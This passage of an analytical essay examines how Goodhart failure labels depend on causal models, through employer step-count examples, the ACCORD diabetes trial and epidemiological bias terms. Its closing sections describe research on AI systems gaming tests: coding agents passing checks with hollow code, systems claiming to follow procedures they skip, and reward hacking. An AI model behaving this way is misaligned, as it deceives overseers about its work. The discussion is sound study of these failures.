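In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) argues that researchers often have good reason to use less detailed variables, which are easier to measure and cover more cases. Biodiversity, for example, combines many facts about an ecosystem, and two habitats with equal biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently. It can still be useful to treat biodiversity as a cause of stability among habitats with similar interactions. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, however, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that a leading account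 of causal explanation constrains variables too little to identify the right level, and that it either fails to favour high-level explanations at all or favours them too strongly.

Two models can also differ when neither is more detailed. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends a result showing that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equivalently. Suppose one analyst describes a pupil by learning V and mark U, while another uses the mark U and its inflation, G = U − V. Each can calculate the other's numbers. If good teaching raises both learning and the mark by 10 points, the first analyst sees both variables change, but the second sees only U change. If the teacher inflates the mark by 10 points through falsification, the first analyst sees only U change, but the second sees both U and G change.

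On the second description, good teaching would count as metric manipulation, because it raises the mark without affecting any other variable in the graph. Manheim and Garrabrant avoid this absurd result because their graphs always include the goal. The analyst therefore can't leave out V, which is what the regulator wants to achieve, or U, which is what the regulator measures.

### Do the regulator's possible actions fix the variables?

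A more practical reply is that the right variables are the ones needed to distinguish between the actions open to the regulator. An employer needs to treat brisk and slow steps separately if it can either start a running club or move the car park, but not if it can only move the car park.

Dong discusses a similar requirement, adopted by the philosopher James Woodward and others, that we treat X as a cause of Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X with respect to Y. According to Dong, whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect we are studying, and the choice of variables depends on the study's aim and context. The statistician Paul Holland went further, holding that only treatments, meaning things an experimenter could in principle assign, can be causes. On that view, moving a car park can be a cause, but having a high step count cannot. Dong considers this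 too restrictive, since scientists routinely treat physical and biological attributes as causes. Still, an analyst can avoid much confusion by naming the employer's action instead of talking about "raising U".

This is a stronger reply than the appeal to detail, because whether the employer can move the car park is a fact about the world. But the right variables depend on the outcomes as well as the available actions. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose stuck front door opens only with a hard push. A variable with two values, hard push or no hard push, is enough to explain whether the door opens. If any push also sets off an alarm, the model needs a third value for a gentle push, even though the homeowner's possible actions have not changed.

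The reply also doesn't settle who the regulator is. The teacher can change marks, and the head can choose pupils for an advanced class, so their possible actions lead to different graphs. In the language-model case, both analysts agree that the developer's action was to run the training process, but they disagree about whether that process selects a model or changes one. A list of the developer's actions won't help them decide.

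### Velocity and frames of reference

One can also accept the argument but deny that it makes labels arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, even though velocity depends on the frame of reference.

The comparison is partly right, because once an analyst has specified the model, other people can check whether a label fits. For example, if we take the summaries as the cases, the language-model failure disappears under sampling. Analysts with different models can also agree about the effects of particular actions. They should all accept that the running club raises fitness by 4 points and that the car park doesn't raise it.

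But we can convert a velocity from the train's frame to the ground's by adding 30. No similar rule converts a causal label into a regressional one, so two analysts who want to compare labels have to compare their models first.

Another difference is that physicists can use any convenient frame, whereas an accurate causal model can be seriously misleading. In one of McDonald's examples, the Prince of Wales promises to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. The palace's timetable and layout prevent him from doing both. In a model that covers only those two possibilities, eating biscuits counts as a cause of the plant's death. Most of us would rather say that the plant died because nobody watered it. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident has to be able to defend the model behind that claim. An analyst who labels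 a Goodhart failure should be able to do the same.

Some philosophers hope to remove the dependence on models. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* develops a theory in which causation does not vary between models. If the theory succeeds, it would settle some disputes about causal arrows, but the analyst would still have to choose a reference population and a regulator.

Another approach is to count one event as a cause of another if at least one suitable model represents it as one. McDonald objects that this makes the redness of the chip a cause of Alice's pecking, although redness is too general to be the cause. If we treated labels in the same way, the altered marks would be both causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant allow several forms to occur together, so this isn't a contradiction. But many failures would then have two or three labels, and somebody who mentioned only one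 would tell us little.

The four-step argument therefore succeeds, but it shows only that a label describes a failure as a particular model represents it. Facts still determine whether the label is correct for that model, and there can be good reasons to prefer one model to another.

### Mechanisms or mistakes

Garrabrant described the four kinds of failure as mechanisms, which suggests that they exist in the world whatever anyone believes. There is a good case for this, because going for a walk when a barometer reads high and pushing its needle to "fair" are different actions with different results, even for someone who has never heard of a causal graph. Analysts need a model to decide which mechanism a complicated event involves, but the difference between selecting and intervening doesn't depend on their model.

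Manheim's writing also supports another view, that the labels classify mistakes. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, his companion post to the paper with Garrabrant, describes causal failure, like regressional and extremal failure, as "always a mistake of understanding". The paper itself states that a causal failure requires neither uncertainty nor an "incorrect understanding" of the relationships, but it later attributes causal failures to mistaken or missing understanding, or to "simple lack of foresight".

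We can compare these statements by adding invented numbers to the paper's windmill example. A single windmill on a plain produces 9 units of power. Windmills slow the wind for one another, so with n windmills, each produces 10 − n units, for a total of n(10 − n).

| Planner | Windmills built | Power predicted from a single windmill | Power produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the slowing | 9 | 81 | 9 |
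| Knows about the slowing | 5 | 45 | 25 |

The first planner made a bad mistake, while the second made the best possible choice, since no number of windmills would produce more than 25 units. In both cases the windmills weakened the relation between the original wind speed and the power produced.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a causal failure requires only that the regulator's action cause the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. It doesn't mention the regulator's beliefs, so both planners have produced a causal effect. The companion post's definition doesn't mention a mistake either. Both definitions therefore support the paper's first statement, that a causal failure doesn't require an incorrect understanding.

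The companion post makes more sense as an account of bad decisions. It is about accidents involving AI, and a system that correctly foresaw an accident would presumably act differently if it wanted to avoid one. For example, the post's planners who removed crop-eating birds produced a causal effect by mistake, as the first windmill planner did. The word "always" is too strong, because the second planner also produced a causal effect.

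The claim about mistakes has a similar problem with regressional failure, which the post calls unavoidable when someone optimises a fixed, imperfect metric without limit. An employer who knows the shrinkage formula will have predicted the shortfall, so any mistake would be relying too heavily on the step count. Extremal failure is more closely connected to ignorance, since model insufficiency is by definition a gap in what the regulator has learned. But a regulator could know that the relation is unreliable at high values of U and still decide to take the risk.

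If a failure is a mistake, the analyst also has to say whose mistake it was. In the comments on the companion post, Manheim imagines a person who asks an AI for a cup of H₂O. The AI knows about heavy water, which is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, but the person doesn't. It supplies equal amounts of ordinary and heavy water, which Manheim says would be disastrous. The AI may understand the causes better than the person does. Manheim says the person should have worded the request differently, but one could equally say that the AI misunderstood what the person wanted.

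### Errors of structure, function and randomness

Mateusz develops the idea of mistakes into a typology that replaces the four labels. In this typology, a Goodhart failure results from an error in the regulator's causal graph. The error is in the graph's *structure* (the set of variables and arrows), *function* (how each variable depends on its causes), or *randomness* (the distribution of the random terms).

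The typology also distinguishes three reasons for an error. The regulator may have learned the wrong thing in the first place. The regulator may have learned the right thing, only for the world to change before the intervention. Or the regulator's own intervention may have made a correct model wrong. Combining the three kinds of error with the three reasons gives nine possibilities, which we can illustrate with invented errors about step counts and fitness:

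| Error | Learned wrongly | World changed | Intervention changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The employer thinks walking builds fitness, but fit people simply walk more | New pedometers start to count bumps on the bus as steps | A reward for walking leads staff to shake their pedometers |
| Function | The employer fits a straight line, but the benefit levels off | New pedometers count only every second step | A long walk to work leaves staff too tired to walk briskly |
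| Randomness | The employer underestimates how much walking habits vary | Habits become more varied when some staff work from home | A job advert about step counts attracts people with unusual habits |

If a random term is simply added to the goal, Mateusz explains, misjudging its distribution doesn't change which action is best. The error matters more when the best action depends on the random quantity, as when a caterer has to order food without knowing how many guests will come.

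Garrabrant's four labels fit into this scheme unevenly. Mateusz treats causal failure as an error of structure and extremal failure as a special case of an error of function. Regressional failure becomes a direct arrow from the action to the proxy, so none of the labels corresponds to an error about randomness. Mateusz treats adversarial failure as a change in the environment since the regulator learned about it, but the third column seems to fit better when the regulator's own reward prompts the cheating, as with the shaken pedometers.

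The typology has a practical advantage because what the regulator believed is a fact about the regulator that plans, emails or computer code may record. If the employer never mentioned the difference between brisk and slow steps in the plan, the analyst has evidence of an omission without having to decide whether slow steps are "really" noise.

Classifying a failure by the error in the regulator's graph still depends on a model. To say that the graph was wrong, the analyst has to compare it with another graph, and the kind of error may depend on which one. Suppose an employer fitted a straight line to steps and fitness, but strain ends the benefit of long walks. The employer's error is one of function if the analyst's graph contains only steps and fitness, but one of structure if it also includes strain.

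Mateusz comes close to acknowledging this. Strictly speaking, setting a variable can never change the structure of a correct causal graph. It can only appear to do so when the graph leaves out something that the relations depend on. Shaking a pedometer was always a possible cause of a high step count, so an analyst who included shaking from the start would say that its value rose from zero, not that the graph changed. The typology also works best for regulators who have something like a causal graph in mind. An employer who rewards high step counts may have no view about what causes what, and the analyst would then have to guess what the employer assumed.

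A more modest view is that abstract categories mainly help people brainstorm about what could go wrong. A particular technique may lack the faults its category suggests and have others that no category would suggest. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a failure can have two labels. An employer who thinks of shaken pedometers under both "causal" and "adversarial" loses only a few seconds.

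## Using the taxonomy to diagnose a failure

A regulator whose proxy has failed needs to choose a remedy, and each label suggests a different one. Some of these remedies conflict, so acting on the wrong label can make the failure worse.

### A remedy for each label

For a regressional failure, *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises the regulator to keep choosing the case with the highest U, because a higher U still means a higher V on average. To do better, the regulator needs a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests judging basketball players by a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience instead of height alone. In the pedometer example, the employer could correct the step count for the length of the walk to the office. People two standard deviations above average on the corrected count have an average V of about 1.37, compared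 with 1.2 for people equally far above average on the original count.

In an extremal failure, the regulator should stop short of extreme values. It can do this by regularisation, which penalises options for being extreme or complicated, or by quantilisation, which picks at random among the better options instead of taking the best. Suppose the employer hires at random from the 10% of ordinary people with the highest step counts. Their average V is about 1.1 if the straight-line relation holds throughout, and about 0.7 if V collapses above U = 1.9. Hiring only people with U = 3 would give an average V of 1.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that quantilisation sacrifices some performance and works only if the regulator knows a safe set of options to draw from.

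In a causal failure, the regulator can go back to choosing among existing cases. For example, choosing an algorithm by its score on some test inputs doesn't change how well the algorithm works. A regulator who has to change the proxy should first check that it causes the goal. Manheim warns that a school that rewards attendance without checking this may fill its classrooms with pupils who sleep or disrupt the lesson.

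Adversarial failures are the hardest to prevent. Garrabrant suggests hiding the proxy from the people it measures, but doubts that this would work against a superintelligent adversary. Manheim also suggests choosing the metric at random or after the fact. However, people may consider a hidden metric unfair, and it gives them no feedback to learn from.

Sometimes a regulator can't hide the metric. In the 2000s the English health service wanted hospitals to aim for short waits in emergency departments, so hospitals had to know the target. According to Thomas and Uminsky, some cancelled operations to move staff into the emergency department, and some made patients wait in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% said they had been. Patients may misremember their waits, but a hospital can influence a survey less easily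 than its own records.

Using several metrics can also make gaming harder. The law firm Clifford Chance, for instance, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. But an extra metric is little use if optimisation raises it along with the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect when their legal model relied on surface features such as jargon. Before training, the score varied from 0.44 to 0.99. After training, almost every answer scored about 0.99 and almost all were wrong, so the score could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

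Garrabrant's other suggestion for adversarial failures shows how remedies can conflict. The regulator picks a very simple proxy and optimises it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything. Someone who wants to go to Mars might ask for the fastest possible plan, because a plan that also involved building a dangerous superintelligence would probably take longer. But the fastest plan would probably involve more acceleration than a human body can survive, which is an extremal failure. Garrabrant stresses that this approach isn't good, only the best one available.

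### What a wrong label costs

We can use the employer's scheme to estimate how much harm a wrong label does. The table gives the average V under each of three policies, depending on what is really happening.

| What is really happening | Push U to 3 | Stop at U = 1.9 | Give up the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer picks from ordinary people (regressional) | 1.80 | 1.14 | 0 |
| The employer sets N (causal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
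| Walking builds fitness until U = 1.9 (extremal) | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |

If the employer is only selecting from ordinary people but calls the failure extremal and stops at 1.9, the employer loses 0.66. If walking builds fitness up to 1.9 but the employer calls the failure causal and stops using step counts, the employer loses 1.14. In that second case, calling the failure regressional and continuing past 1.9 would lose just as much.

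When the employer sets N, no step count helps. V is 0 whether U rises to 4 or is capped at 1.9. The table doesn't include the time that staff waste walking from a distant car park, and that wasted time is a good reason to give up that scheme.

For an employer choosing between the first two policies, stopping at 1.9 gains 1.14 if the failure is extremal and loses 0.66 if it is regressional. It is therefore the better choice on average unless the regressional reading is at least 1.7 times as likely as the extremal one.

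The employer may also be able to combine remedies by hiring people who already have step counts just below 1.9. Ordinary people with that step count have an average V of about 1.14 in all three situations, so this policy never falls more than 0.66 short of either the best result in the table or the result of hiring at U = 3. But it works only if the candidates resemble the ordinary staff. In the very noisy pool, with a noise coefficient of 5, the same policy would give a V of about 0.04, and the employer would need a better proxy.

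### A procedure for diagnosis

An analyst can take the steps below before settling on a label:

1. List the goal, the proxy and anything else that might affect either.
2. Draw the arrows between them, with alternative graphs where the evidence is unclear.
3. State which cases showed the original relation between U and V, and over what range.
4. List what the optimiser can change, what it can only choose among, and who else gains from a high U.
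5. Label the failure under each plausible graph.
6. If the labels differ, run the test that separates them, or choose a remedy that does acceptably under all of them.

The analyst can skip the test if every plausible label leads to the same remedy. Choosing a remedy that works under all the graphs also makes sense when the test would be slow or dangerous, as it often is in medicine.

### Blood sugar in the ACCORD trial

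Doctors judge diabetes treatment partly by HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) tested whether lowering HbA1c to a normal level would prevent heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease.

*Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the trial enrolled more than ten thousand North American patients at high risk of heart disease, with an average HbA1c of 8.3%. Their doctors aimed for less than 6% in the intensive group and 7.0–7.9% in the standard group. The intensive group reached 6.4%, but 257 of its patients died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment two years early.

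Let V be survival, and let U be higher when HbA1c is lower. We can use the 4,345 Europeans with diabetes described in *HbA1c Measured in Stored Erythrocytes Is Positively Linearly Associated with Mortality* as a reference population. Their risk of death was 11% higher for each extra percentage point of HbA1c, and the relation was linear. Since the intensive group ended about one point below the standard group, this relation predicts about 183 deaths in the intensive group rather than the 257 that occurred.

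The doctors could change HbA1c only through treatment, and the intensive group took more drugs. The failure is causal if the drugs lowered HbA1c but killed some patients through a side effect, and extremal if an average blood sugar this low was itself dangerous for these patients.

The other two labels are less plausible. Noise in HbA1c would make the benefit smaller than expected, but it wouldn't cause extra deaths. The doctors presumably wanted their patients to live, so the adversarial label doesn't fit either, though it might if a health service paid clinics for every patient below 6%.

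Some evidence supports the extremal reading. *J-curve relationship between long term glycemic control and mortality in diabetic patients* followed people treated for heart attacks and found that mortality was lowest when HbA1c was between 6.5% and 7.0%. The risk of death was about twice as high at or below 6.5%. However, the European data showed no such curve, and illness can itself lower HbA1c, so the low values may have been a sign of poor health rather than a cause of death.

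On the causal reading, the main suspected cause of the deaths is severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that it was more common in the intensive group and that researchers suspected that it contributed to the deaths. But *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* cites a later analysis which found that, among patients who had reported severe hypoglycaemia, annual mortality was higher under standard treatment.

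Despite that result, intensive treatment could still raise mortality through hypoglycaemia, as an invented example shows. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are frail. Severe hypoglycaemia affects 20 frail patients in each group, plus 9 other patients under standard treatment and 90 under intensive treatment. Frail patients have a 10% annual risk of death and the others 1%, and hypoglycaemia adds 2 percentage points to either risk. Mortality among patients with hypoglycaemia is then about 9% under standard treatment and 5% under intensive treatment, because most of those affected under standard treatment are frail. Yet intensive treatment causes 81 extra cases of hypoglycaemia, each of which raises the patient's risk of death.

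The choice of drug may matter too. UKPDS, an earlier British trial, treated one group intensively with metformin, and *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* reports that mortality in this group was 36% lower than under conventional treatment. Metformin lowers HbA1c, so this result doesn't show that the drug has benefits apart from that effect.

The patients also differed, since UKPDS treated people with newly diagnosed diabetes and ACCORD treated people who had had it for years. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* mentions this as an explanation for the conflicting results. An analyst who takes newly diagnosed patients as the reference population could therefore call the ACCORD failure extremal even if an HbA1c of 6.4% is common, because ACCORD's patients were outside that population.

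Researchers could distinguish between the causal and extremal readings by randomly assigning patients to different drugs with the same low HbA1c target. The causal label would fit better if the extra deaths occurred with only some of the drugs, and the extremal label would fit better if they occurred with all of them. But such a trial would expose patients to a target that has already been linked to extra deaths.

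Combining a moderate target with drugs that have reduced deaths in trials is safer because it should work reasonably well under both readings. Giving up HbA1c altogether would probably be a mistake. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* also reports that intensive treatment in ACCORD and two similar trials reduced damage to small blood vessels. If V were the prevention of that damage, ACCORD wouldn't count as a Goodhart failure.

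### How epidemiologists label biases

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with names. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) notes that statisticians and economists sometimes use "selection bias" for what epidemiologists call "confounding by indication", and proposes using causal graphs to define such terms.

On their definitions, confounding occurs when an exposure and an outcome share a cause. Smoking, for example, leads people to carry matches and also causes lung cancer, so carrying matches correlates with lung cancer. Selection bias occurs when researchers look only at cases with a particular value of a common effect of two variables. The comparison among ACCORD patients who had hypoglycaemia may be an example, since intensive treatment and frailty can both cause hypoglycaemia.

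The same name can refer to two different causal graphs. "Healthy worker bias" may refer to a comparison of factory workers with the general population, in which good health helps people both get the job and live longer. Hernán and colleagues classify this as confounding. The name may also refer to a study of a factory chemical that includes only people still at work. If the chemical made some people leave and poor health made others leave, this is selection bias.

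The label doesn't always matter. In another of their examples, researchers study whether exercise prevents heart disease, but include only firefighters. People who like exercise are more likely to become firefighters. Family background also affects who becomes a firefighter and, through childhood diet, who gets heart disease. Exercise and heart disease will therefore correlate among firefighters even if exercise has no effect. By definition this is selection bias, but the researchers would have to adjust for family background whatever they called it.

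In other studies, the causal structure determines the method. When a treatment changes over time, a common way of removing confounding can introduce selection bias, and a causal graph shows when this will happen. Hernán and Robins write in a later textbook, *Causal Inference* (2024), that the choice of terminology usually has no practical consequences, but that ignoring the causal structure can lead to apparent paradoxes.

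*Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a procedure much like the one above. Researchers describe the ideal trial that would answer their question and draw the graph their analysis assumes. They then draw a graph of plausible violations of those assumptions and correct for all the resulting biases together.

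In simulations based on a study of breastfeeding and asthma, correcting one bias at a time left an error of roughly half the true effect or more. Correcting all of them together reduced the error to about 5%. Wijesuriya and colleagues built the simulations, so they knew which biases were present. In the real study, the corrections made little difference.

An analyst who finds one mechanism behind a Goodhart failure shouldn't assume that it explains the whole shortfall. Even if the HbA1c target in ACCORD was too low, the drugs might also have had a harmful side effect.

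### Labels in recent papers

Recent papers on AI often apply the Goodhart labels without a causal graph. Belenky and colleagues state some causal assumptions in words, for example that tests are a symptom of good code and don't cause it. Some of their other labels are harder to justify. They call a failure regressional if the correlation between proxy and goal gets worse under optimisation. Their example is an agent that makes code fast but impossible to maintain, which sounds more like a trade-off, and many analysts would call that extremal. They also apply the extremal label to 2,243 runs in which coding agents passed the checks with hollow implementations. The causal label would fit too if the agents passed by a route that bypassed the real work.

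*The Compliance Gap* (2026) concerns AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. A system might say it will read each file individually and then load them all at once, and nine human raters couldn't tell from the text alone whether a system had complied. The paper labels its theorem regressional because the correlation between reward and goal "breaks at the optimum". But in the simplest regressional model, the relation between U and V never breaks. Training can improve the text without changing the behaviour, which seems more important here and suggests a causal failure. A reader could check this by drawing a causal graph from the paper's formal assumptions about text and behaviour.

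The optimiser's actions affect the gap between proxy and goal, since picking people by step count and moving the car park had different results with the same pedometer. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats the gap as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends, and it may be right that intentions are irrelevant.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, is more cautious. It treats problems such as a preference for wordy answers only as candidates for the Goodhart categories. It argues that the taxonomy can help researchers design tests but can't establish which mechanism caused a failure. This seems right, and researchers who want to identify the mechanism could state a causal model and test it.

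Researchers can also classify failures without knowing their causes, as Majka and El-Mhamdi do by looking at what happens to V. A developer can use their categories to decide whether to stop optimising, but will need some idea of the causes to decide what to do instead.

### Working from the graph without labels

A practitioner could skip the labels and reason directly from the graph. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* (Shrier and Platt, 2008) offers medical researchers a six-step method for dealing with confounding and selection bias this way. The employer could do something similar, and labelling the car-park failure "causal" would add nothing to what the graph already shows.

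This objection is strong for anyone who already has a complete and accurate model. But most regulators don't have one when a proxy fails, and the labels can help them build it. The regressional label prompts them to ask what else affects the proxy, the causal label whether their action affects the goal, and the adversarial label who else gains from a high score. Manheim recommends imagining how people could game a metric before introducing it, and a regulator can do that without a complete causal graph.

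The extremal label draws attention to the range over which a relationship holds, which the arrows don't show. An arrow from steps to fitness looks the same whether the benefit continues forever or stops at U = 1.9. Someone who looks only at the arrows could push U far beyond the observed range.

Labels can also help people find a remedy quickly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories that roughly match remedies. Developers usually need to change the reward if it is flawed, and fix the environment if the agent exploits a bug or a missing rule there. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environment together define the task. The boat that circled to hit the same reward blocks could belong in either category, since developers could reward progress round the track or stop the blocks from reappearing. Developers who disagree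 about the category could try either fix and see whether the boat finishes the race.
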